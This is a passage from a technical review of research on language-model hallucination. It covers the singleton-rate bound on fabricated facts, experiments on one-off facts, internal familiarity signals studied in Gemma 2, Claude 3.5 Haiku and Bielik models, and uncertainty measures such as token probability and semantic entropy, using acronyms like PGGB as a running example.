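Kalai and colleagues give the proof in a supplement. The training text contains no information about a question it never answers, so we can imagine that chance picks the right answer after training has finished. Whatever the model has learned, it will get half the items about that question wrong on average. The earlier bound then implies that nearly all its answers to such questions will be wrong, and the share of such questions is about sr by Turing's estimate.

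The theorem does not imply that a model gets the singletons themselves wrong. Their number only indicates how many facts the text left out altogether. To show that the bound is nearly as strong as it can be, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that memorises every answer in the training text, including those that appear once, and guesses at random on the rest. This program is perfectly calibrated, and with a probability of at least 99% its error rate satisfies

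err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

Real models do not memorise this well. They also get wrong many facts that the training text contained, and the theorem does not cover those errors.

### An example with acronym glossaries

Suppose the training text contains N glossary entries, each giving an acronym and its expansion, and 20% of the entries are singletons. As before, each four-letter acronym has 10,000 possible expansions, of which 9,999 are wrong. The table shows what the theorem guarantees if δ is zero.

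| Glossary entries (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lowest possible error rate | Highest error rate of the memorising program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | no guarantee | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 8.2% | 21.3% |
| 10 million | 4.2% | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.5% | 20.1% |
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 19.5% | 20.0% |

With 100 million entries, the bound is close to the singleton rate. Below about 310,000 entries, the correction terms add up to more than 20% and the bound is no longer informative. Below about 7,900, it gives no information even if every entry is a singleton. At these sizes the mathematics can't rule out a lucky sample with the required certainty, but that does not mean that models trained on small glossaries make fewer errors.

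A singleton rate of 20% may be too high for real acronyms. Barnett and Doubleday found that 30% of distinct medical acronyms occurred only once, but the theorem's rate is the number of singletons divided by the total number of occurrences. Another 49% of the acronyms occurred at least twice and the remaining 21% at least 11 times, so singletons made up at most 0.30 / (0.30 + 2 × 0.49 + 11 × 0.21), or about 8%, of all occurrences. The true figure must be much lower, because common acronyms occur thousands of times.

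This low figure depends on the theorem's assumption that users ask about each acronym as often as the training text mentions it. People usually ask about acronyms they don't recognise, which also tend to be rare in print, rather than common ones like DNA. Kalai and colleagues concede that the assumption is unrealistic and expect error rates to be higher when it doesn't hold.

Collecting more text may not help much either. Kalai and Vempala point out that many kinds of data contain a few very common items and many rare ones, and that the share of items that occur exactly once often stays about the same as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from their training text, which can leave a repeated fact appearing only once.

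### How arbitrary an expansion is

The theorem treats all candidates as equally likely, but an acronym's letters and field rule out most phrases and make some of the others more likely. If only 20 plausible expansions remained, 19 of them wrong, the second term in the bound would grow from almost nothing to 2/19 (10.5%). With 100 million entries, the guaranteed minimum error rate would then fall from 18.5% to about 8%. Most of that drop comes from a looser bound rather than fewer errors, because a model guessing blindly among 20 equally likely phrases is still wrong 95% of the time.

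Ambiguous acronyms, such as UA with its 18 medical meanings, also weaken the bound. If ten words could fit each letter of UA, there are 100 possible expansions, of which 82 are wrong. The general bound subtracts the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones. With abstention counted as valid, this ratio is 19/82, or 23%. A question with this many right answers is easier to get right by luck if the grader accepts all of them.

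It makes a bigger difference when some answers are more likely than others. Kalai and Vempala admit that their bound weakens if some people are "predictable eaters", who have the same lunch in the same place every day, because a model can learn the habit and guess correctly. Acronyms have predictable parts too. In a text about comparing genomes, the P in PGGB could well stand for "pangenome". In the test by Jiang and colleagues, a few lines of surrounding code helped GPT-4o in the same way.

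In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They add a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. When a model guesses within this frontier, its expected ratio of true to false statements lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If context made each plausible acronym expansion 25% likely to be right, a model that guessed among them would produce, on average, one correct expansion for every three fabrications.

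They tested the idea by fine-tuning open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to predict the formulas of materials from their properties. The share of one-off examples, meaning combinations of chemical elements that appear once, ranged from zero to 100% across the training sets. On unseen materials from the same database snapshot as its training set, gpt-oss-20b produced more correct new formulas when that share was higher, but also more false ones. A combination of elements that appears once is a looser criterion than a fact that appears once, and chemistry has more structure than acronyms do. Still, the experiment suggests that partial patterns turn some fabrications into correct guesses without removing the rest.

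The expansion of an acronym given without its field is therefore close to the arbitrary facts the theorem covers. A sentence of context makes the expansion partly predictable, so the theorem then overstates how often a model has to be wrong.

### Why models also invent citations

Invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations, which suggests that models don't fabricate only facts that the training text left out. Kalai and colleagues note that authors want people to know about their work, so a paper's title usually appears in several places, such as a personal web page, a CV, a journal site and the reference lists of other papers. The singleton rate for titles should therefore be low.

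Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model of the data. Their bound also covers this case, because a classifier can fail for lack of a good representation as well as for lack of information. Their example is the trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "She was completely out of" or "He was completely out of", such a model cannot use the first word to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because that word is too far back. If both sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

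Modern models have different weaknesses, such as counting letters. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It processes the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out first and correctly counted one D.

Language models probably get citations wrong because they store them imperfectly. A database keeps each title exactly, but a neural network has to encode titles in the same parameters as everything else it learns. Kalai and Vempala note that this could cause errors even if a model had far more parameters than there are articles. The explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it on citations. The Type A errors in HALoGEN, such as those about senators' colleges, offer some indirect support. Some citations, such as those to a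 minor court case or a paper that hardly anyone has cited, may also be rarer than the argument assumes.

If a fact is missing from the training text, no change to the model can recover it. If the text contains the fact but the model has stored it badly, a better model could recall it, or a database built from the same text could supply it.

### Whether the bound applies to a model that can abstain

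Under the singleton theorem, "I don't know" is a valid answer and the training text can contain plenty of it, but this doesn't stop a calibrated model from fabricating answers. People write "I don't know" when they lack the answer, and a model that imitates them will abstain about as often as they do, regardless of what it has learned. On questions outside its training text, the memorising program abstains as often as the source would and otherwise guesses.

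A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration, most simply by answering "I don't know" every time. If that answer makes up only 5% of the training text but 100% of the model's output, δ is 0.95 and the bound allows an error rate of zero. In the glossary example, a more useful model would give the right expansion for every acronym in its training text and abstain on the others, so it would never be wrong. Its high-probability answers would make up 100% of its output but only about 80% of the source, so δ would be about 0.20, enough to cancel out the singleton rate.

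*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes hallucinations as inevitable only for base models. A database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to any question it didn't contain. Post-training can push a model towards this behaviour, but not if developers score it on accuracy alone.

Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study models that produce statements outside their training text, a property they call innovation. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and very few are, then a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. They also show that a larger corpus cannot remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating. Their setting does not include abstention, which lets a model respond to an unfamiliar question without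 asserting anything new. For arbitrary facts, then, a model can avoid fabrication by keeping to what it has learned and abstaining on the rest.

### Experiments on one-off facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between one-off facts and hallucination. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, and trained them on 10,000 short records from the film database IMDb. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the share of one-off facts from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated. As that share increased, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

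The rise is only half as steep as the singleton rate alone would suggest, so the singleton rate is a poor predictor of the exact hallucination rate. This is consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns tried to fit a precise formula, but its coefficients varied too much across model types and datasets.

They then fine-tuned two versions each of the language models T5 and GPT-2 on invented biographies with details such as birth date, college and employer. When more of the biographies were repeated, the models learned faster and hallucinated less. The models also made fewer mistakes when completing prompts about a particular person's birthday, a task closer to answering a user's question.

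The theory also predicts that a less calibrated model can hallucinate less. Miao and Kearns took a training set in which about 28% of the facts appeared only once and, in the last part of training, repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose, and the smaller T5 model hallucinated about 40% less. This worked less well with GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chat models. Repeating examples at the end of training made GPT-2 hallucinate more, and repeating them at the start reduced hallucination by only 8% to 10%.

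Kalai and Vempala reviewed the study for the journal that published it, but the main result is easy to check because the experimenters controlled all the training data. A more serious limitation is that all the models were tiny by current standards. The gpt-oss-20b experiment used a much larger model and found an effect in the same direction, but it too relied on fine-tuning. Neither study compared a leading model's errors with how often the facts occur in its pretraining text.

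### Repetition, model size and recall

The singleton theorem concerns facts that the training text leaves out, but models also have trouble with facts that it mentions only a few times. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered a question more accurately when the training text contained more documents relevant to it. Larger models did better on rare facts, but they estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about them well through size alone. Uzunoglu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence of unreliable recall.

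The AA-Omniscience results from November 2025 also suggest that larger models recall more. Claude 4.1 Opus answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku, from Anthropic's line of smaller models. But Anthropic does not publish the sizes of these models, and differences in training may account for part of the gap.

Making a model larger can help only with facts that the training text contains. The singleton bound has no term for the number of parameters, so a larger model that stays calibrated is under the same pressure to guess about facts the text lacks. The three assistants' fabricated answers about PGGB, a pangenome tool, could have come from poor recall of a rare fact or from a gap in the training text. The paper on PGGB was already in print, so poor recall may explain at least some of them.

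## Recognising a name without knowing the facts about it

If the assistants' answers about PGGB came from poor recall, the models may have recognised the abbreviation without being able to expand it. Familiarity is an internal signal that a model has encountered a name before, whether or not it can recall facts about it. Knowledge of a fact is narrower and shows only when the model answers a particular question correctly. For example, a scientist's name can be very familiar to a model that cannot name any of the scientist's papers.

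This suggests that a model fabricates when it recognises a name, and so answers, but lacks the fact it needs. If so, models should abstain on names that were not in their training data, answer correctly about famous ones, and fabricate mostly about those in between. The small test by Fan and colleagues, on made-up and obscure artworks and papers, fits this pattern, but it measured only answers. A stronger test has to find the familiarity signal inside a model, change it and check whether the answers change too.

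### A signal for unknown names in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this with the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked the model to fill in facts about each one. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded names with exactly one right answer.

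These labels measure recall rather than past exposure. A player who appeared a few times in the training data, but about whom the model got nothing right, went into the same group as a player who never appeared there. The discarded names probably included many half-familiar ones, which matter most for the explanation above.

To find the signal, the team used sparse autoencoders. At each layer, the model's internal state for a token is a vector x, whose numbers seldom mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that turns x into a much longer list, a(x), in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

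x ≈ a(x) W_dec + b_dec

Its training minimises

‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₀

where SAE(x) is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second counts the non-zero entries, which forces the autoencoder to describe each vector with only a few of them. Researchers call these entries latents. Each latent has its own direction in the model's internal state (a row of W_dec), and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as positive sentiment.

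Ferrando and colleagues then gave every latent a separation score, based on whether it was active at the last token of each name:

separation score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A latent that was active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. The team calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the latent with the highest minimum score across the four. They reversed the search to find a latent that responds to known names. The best latents were in the middle layers.

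The "unknown" latent responded to the nonexistent player Wilson Brown and to altered titles such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Adding one letter to a famous name was enough to trigger the same response, as with "Michael Joordan".

### Changing the signal

To test whether the signal affects answers, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names and counted how often it declined. They repeated the questions while adding a multiple of a latent's direction, d, to the internal state:

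x_new = x + αd

Researchers call this steering. The model declined some of the questions without steering, slightly fewer with the "known" direction added, and almost all of them with the "unknown" direction added. In individual examples, steering made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player and invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss.

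These additions were about twice as large as the internal state itself, and a push that strong could disrupt a model in many ways. The team therefore compared the results with those from ten random latents. They also ran the opposite experiment and removed the "unknown" direction. For every weight matrix W that writes to the internal state, they subtracted the part that lies along d:

W_new = W − (W dᵀ)d

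No part of the model could then write in that direction, and the model declined far fewer questions. This is better evidence than steering that the model normally uses the signal, because it doesn't depend on an unnaturally large change to the activations. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The signal also affects how the model retrieves facts. Models move information between tokens through components called attention heads. Early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy facts from there to the place where the answer begins. These later heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even for known names, and adding the "known" direction increased it.

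The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but steering with the directions they revealed also affected whether the chat model declined to answer. This suggests that the base model already had the familiarity signal and that fine-tuning connected it to refusals. The signal had much less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When the team asked "Are you sure you know" a particular player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only slightly.

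### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines, and how it slips

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement for part of the model from 30 million features, which resemble latents, and labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. For a given prompt, they could then graph how features strengthened or weakened one another in producing the next token. They tested the graphs by changing the features in the original model.

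One prompt used an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. Without chat formatting, the model continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport he plays, the model replied with an apology that it could find no definitive record of him. According to the graph, a group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features that respond to any chat prompt activated this group, so the model declined by default. A set of "unfamiliar name" features added to the effect.

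When the user asked about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activated features for known names and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. The model answered "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a sport seemingly at random, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical".

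This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had activated several of the "known" features, though more weakly than Jordan's. Once the researchers had substantially weakened these features, the model declined to answer.

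The model may have been unable to produce a correct title because it had stored the information imperfectly, which Kalai and colleagues blame for false citations. It answered anyway because it was familiar with the author. The title it gave was real but wrongly attributed to that author, and the same failure could also lead a model to invent a title.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples are successes. They also had to change features by very large amounts compared with the features' normal activity. Unexpectedly, activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The Karpathy case shows that familiarity with a name can allow a false answer, but a handful of prompts cannot show how many fabrications arise this way.

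### Familiarity and correct answers in four Polish models

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured how familiarity and accuracy change with model size, which neither of the studies above did. It tested four models from Bielik, a Polish-language family, ranging from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Brzezinka asked the models, in Polish, to say in one sentence who or what each name was.

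The study's main measure was how widely activity spreads across a layer's neurons just before the model starts to answer. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, then

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ²

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and 0.25 if four neurons share it equally. The entropy S rises as activity spreads out. Brzezinka expected a familiar name to produce concentrated activity and an unfamiliar one to produce activity spread over more neurons. The study also used a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's internal state.

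AUROC is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of another, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. Across the four categories and four models, the better of the two spread measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, and the trained probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. The spread measures separated famous from obscure names about equally well, at 0.96 to 1.00. That comparison uses only real names, so its result cannot come from invented names looking odd.

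Obscure and invented names were much harder to tell apart, at 0.65 to 0.82. Even the lower figure overstates the signal, because Brzezinka reports the score from the best layer for each comparison. When the study shuffled the labels of famous and invented athletes and picked the best layer again, chance alone often produced values near 0.65 and occasionally above 0.70. The models' activity is therefore a much better guide to whether a name is familiar than to whether it is real.

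Brzezinka also collected five answers for each athlete's name and had another AI model grade those about the famous athletes. Strict grading required all five answers to be factually correct. Lenient grading allowed omissions and answers cut off by the length limit, but still required the right person and sport and no invented major achievements.

| Bielik model | AUROC, famous vs invented athletes (better spread measure) | Famous athletes with five correct answers, strict (of 42) | Famous athletes with five correct answers, lenient (of 42) |
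|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model could tell famous athletes from invented ones almost as well as the largest, but was far worse at describing the famous ones. Small models often identified the person correctly and then added a false honour, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. In these answers, the model recognised the name without knowing the fact, as the explanation predicts.

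Familiarity was also a poor guide to which answers about famous athletes were wrong. In the 11B model, the better spread measure separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.68, slightly worse than a simple measure of uncertainty about the answer's first token (0.70). The probe reached 0.93, but Brzezinka treats this as suggestive because the incorrect group had only nine athletes. Ferrando and colleagues got a similar result in an earlier Gemma chat model. To predict wrong answers, they had to look for a different latent, which responds to text about undisclosed or unknown information, and it reached only 0.73.

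Brzezinka compared the spread measures with semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Semantic entropy was worse at separating famous from invented athletes, at 0.71 to 0.83, and needed five answers per name instead of one pass over the prompt. It was better at predicting incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. However, that test included all 126 athletes, two-thirds of them obscure or invented, while the spread measures were tested for this only on the 42 famous ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better at catching a false claim about a familiar person.

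Despite the strong internal signal, the Bielik models almost never abstained. Their 2,520 answers about athletes included two refusals, both from the 11B model, and one hedged answer. The prompts asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged abstention but did not rule it out. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma 4 12B declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. A smaller Gemma 4 model did this for none of them. Differences in training probably explain much of the gap between Bielik and Gemma 4 12B, since both have similar internal signals.

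### Fabrication about names a model does not recognise

The Bielik results also contradict part of the explanation. These models described nonexistent athletes even though their internal states marked the names as unfamiliar, so a model can fabricate details about a name it does not recognise. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split in a panel of models. Refusals were common for little-known names and rare for famous ones, but one group of models never refused and wrote a confident biography for every name.

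The type of question matters too. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented companies, stars, landmarks and other subjects. One model placed the nonexistent Tedoso Hall in the United States. The researchers suspected that models can answer some questions with a general rule that works on any name, of the form

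ô = W s + b

Here s is the model's internal representation of the subject, ô is the predicted representation of the answer, and W and b are the same for every subject. A rule like this predicts a landmark's country fairly well, but a company's chief executive less well. Across 15 types of question, the models made up answers more often on the types where the rule fitted better, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84.

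If a model has such a rule, it can produce an answer of the right kind without having stored any fact about the subject. The correlations don't prove that models do this. Some questions also have fewer plausible answers than others, and Lu and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of this from the one they were testing.

In the smallest models, refusal can depend on cues other than familiarity. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model did not decline any of the 153 questions about obscure facts that had probably been in its training text, such as the winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, and it got about two-thirds of them wrong. All 147 refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year.

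Kazei also searched the model's internal states for a concentrated feature specific to fabrication and found none. Fabrication looked like an ordinary attempt to answer in which the fact was missing. Steering the model towards refusal changed how most of its wrong answers began, but only about a third became actual refusals.

A signal that researchers can read may also have no useful effect on the answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction that perfectly distinguished invented names from real ones pushed the model towards fabricating instead of refusing. When asked about the capital of "Norlandia", the model was about to repeat the first part of the name, and the rest of its internal state was roughly 12 times larger than the part that identified the name as fake. The removal experiment on Gemma 2 matters because it showed that the model used the signal to decline,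 which good detection alone would not have shown.

Even a signal that favours abstention can be too weak. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their unanswerable questions had no definitive answer or lacked the necessary information. Just before the model began to respond, the researchers compared its scores for two tokens:

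Δ = score of the best token for starting an answer − score of the best token for abstaining

A positive Δ means the model is about to answer. Δ was generally lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was still zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and often could not reverse the result.

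This is almost the opposite of the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model declines by default and recognition has to overcome that default. The difference may come from the models' training, or from the questions, since the ten-model study's questions did not test name recognition. Either way, the original explanation that recognition can cause fabrication applies only to a model that has learned to decline when a name is unfamiliar. A model that hasn't learned this can fabricate whether or not it recognises the name.

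### Neurons for individual names

A general familiarity signal does not show how a particular name leads to the facts about it. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for entity cells, which are single neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or other named thing. They searched seven models using 200 popular names and scored each neuron by

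stability = (average activity)² / standard deviation of activity

with activity measured relative to its level on unrelated prompts. A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly to a name and does so in many different sentences. For 99% of the names, the highest-scoring neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was in one of the first six layers.

The team then tested whether these neurons affect recall. Suppressing the neuron for Barack Obama reduced a measure of the model's recall about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump barely changed. Suppression caused a similarly selective loss for 131 of the 200 names. In a second test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the neuron for the missing name. The model then ranked a correct answer among its five most likely next tokens for 63.3% of the questions it could answer with the name present, compared with 1.8%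 when they activated another name's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each name, which may make the result look better than a fixed strength would.

The effect was much weaker in some other models:

| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test (of 200) | Of those, neurons that also passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 (57%) |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 (62%) |
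| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 (36%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 (13%) |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 (13%) |

The result for OLMo is less clear than its 62% suggests, because suppressing a neuron for one name also affected recall about another. By comparison, Ferrando and colleagues found signals for known and unknown names in Llama 3.1 8B, so a model can apparently have a general signal of familiarity without relying on one neuron per name.

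Even in Qwen2.5-7B, some neurons may respond to part of a name or to related names. Yona and colleagues' full list assigns one neuron to both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and another to both Troy and Helen of Troy. The study covers only popular names, so it does not show what happens when a name has no neuron of its own.

### What could make an acronym familiar

The closest evidence on acronyms in these studies comes from Yona and colleagues, who found the same top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B for "FBI" and for the agency's full name. A common acronym can therefore lead to the same internal representation as the full phrase. But none of the experiments described here measured familiarity while asking a model to expand an unfamiliar acronym, so applying their results to PGGB involves some guesswork.

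A model could treat an acronym as familiar without having learned what it stands for. For example, its training data may include many papers that use the acronym but never define it.

A model may also recognise only parts of the string. Nearly every short string of capitals overlaps with established abbreviations, and if a model reads PGGB as two or more tokens, each could have appeared many times in its training data. Claude Sonnet 4's answer about the power company PG&E would fit this explanation. But the evidence on near matches is mixed. A single extra letter in "Michael Joordan" activated the "unknown" latent in Gemma 2, while most misspellings of Barack Obama still led to the same neuron as the correct spelling in Qwen2.5-7B. People's names also contain more clues than acronyms. A model can learn that an unusual surname after a common first name is probably unfamiliar, but a string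 of capitals has no such structure.

Helmholtz HZI's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* notes that species names follow such a rigid format that even an invented one looks right. Invented acronyms look right for the same reason.

A model may treat an ambiguous acronym such as UA as familiar because it knows one meaning well, even though the user has another in mind. A familiarity signal tied to the letters therefore could not show whether the model knows the meaning the user needs. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested models on names with several possible readings. The models chose the right reading 85% of the time on average, but as little as 75% when the prompt gave too little context.

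Finally, a model may not need to recognise an acronym to expand it, because it can assemble a phrase to fit any string of letters, much as the models assigned a country to an invented landmark. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something related in reverse when a prompt asked it to join the first letters of four words. It worked out the letters separately, and its internal features gave no sign that it had recognised the resulting word in advance.

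Researchers could test these possibilities by adapting the Bielik study to acronyms. They would need common acronyms, rare ones and strings that nobody has used, all of similar length. Most of the unused strings would need at least four letters, because authors have used nearly all the three-letter ones. If familiarity causes the fabrications, models that can abstain should do so most often on the unused strings, and weakening the "known" features should make them abstain on rare acronyms such as PGGB. If the models invent expansions for all the unused strings too, the letters alone are probably enough to prompt an answer.

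## Signals of uncertainty in probabilities, repeated answers and internal states

The familiarity signal in Gemma 2 appears before the model starts its answer, because it depends only on the name in the question. Other signals appear while the model is writing, or only after it has answered the same question several times. The signals also measure different things, and a model can recognise the letters PGGB, give the same expansion every time and still be wrong.

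| Signal | When researchers can read it | What it measures | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Before the answer | Whether the model has met the name | Internal states |
| Token probability | During the answer | How strongly the model favours this exact wording | Output probabilities |
| Probe on the answer | During the answer | How likely the answer is to be correct | Internal states, and many answers already marked right or wrong |
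| Semantic entropy | After several answers | How much the answers differ in meaning | Repeated answers to one question |

### Token probability

The signal that takes the least computation is the probability a model gives to its own answer. It works well when each answer has only one wording, as in a multiple-choice test. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o's probability for the option it chose separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. But the raw probabilities were much too high. The team had to divide the model's scores by 4.1 to get probabilities that roughly matched its accuracy.

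Token probability can be a misleading measure of a model's certainty because a free answer can express the same meaning in many ways. Suppose a model always gives the correct expansion of DNA but has ten equally likely ways to phrase the answer. Each wording then has a probability of 0.10. If the same model is equally likely to give either of two invented expansions of PGGB, and has only one way of writing each, each has a probability of 0.50. Token probability would therefore rate a guess about PGGB five times as high as a correct answer about DNA.

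Long answers also look less certain than short ones, because the probabilities of their tokens are multiplied together. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 7 tokens has a probability of 0.48 and one of 20 tokens only 0.12. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the logarithm of the probability over the tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that this correction has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification. Averaging can also hide a single uncertain token. In an invented expansion, the first word may be a wild guess while the rest are easy to predict from it, as "Held" is from "Privately".

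### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues deal with the wording problem by measuring uncertainty over meanings. Their method, which builds on a 2023 proposal by Kuhn and colleagues, has the model answer a question ten times. A second model then groups the answers. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. The probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings s that express it, and semantic entropy (SE) measures how widely the model's answers spread over the meanings:

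P(c) = Σ P(s), over all s that mean c

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), over all meanings c

A simpler version performs about as well without access to probabilities. It sets P(c) to the share of sampled answers that have meaning c.

The table below gives made-up answers to two questions. The first question specifies genomics to exclude the real meanings of PGGB in other fields.

| What does PGGB stand for in genomics? | Times | What does DNA stand for? | Times |
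|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-Genome Gene Browser | 4 | Deoxyribonucleic acid | 4 |
| Population Genetics Graph Builder | 2 | DNA stands for deoxyribonucleic acid | 2 |
| Plant Gene and Genome Bank | 2 | It stands for deoxyribonucleic acid | 2 |
| PanGenome Graph Builder | 1 | DNA is short for deoxyribonucleic acid | 1 |
| Paired Genome Gap Bridging | 1 | The letters mean deoxyribonucleic acid | 1 |

A program that compares only the strings finds five different answers in each column, in the same proportions, and so gives both questions the same entropy. Grouping by meaning leaves the PGGB column as it is, with five meanings:

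SE = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.47

All the DNA answers fall into one group with P(c) = 1, so their entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. The entropy of ten samples is highest when no two answers agree, at ln 10, or about 2.30.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to a question vary in meaning. A system can use it to decide when to abstain or look something up, but not to identify the one correct expansion among the ten PGGB answers.

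Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and simple arithmetic. Across all 30 combinations of model and question set, its average AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for showing the model its own answers and asking whether the best one was true.

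The method catches errors that change from one sample to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They call the G12D answer a confabulation because it is arbitrary. Kim and colleagues use the word differently and would call that answer a slip, because the model gave the right answer on another try.

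Ambiguity also raises semantic entropy. If the question about PGGB did not mention genomics, a model that knew all three real meanings might give one of them in four answers out of ten and each of the others in three. Its entropy would be about 1.09, although every answer would be right. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to distinguish variation caused by ambiguity from variation caused by ignorance, so for acronyms the method works best when the question names a field.

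The grouping step can go wrong too. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The program treated these as different meanings, so it flagged a correct answer. It also compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) point out that the result can therefore depend on the order of the answers. They let each answer belong partly to several groups and report that this makes the estimates more stable when there are few samples.

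### Probes

A probe needs only one answer. To train one, researchers have a model answer many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and record the model's internal state h at a chosen layer and token. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

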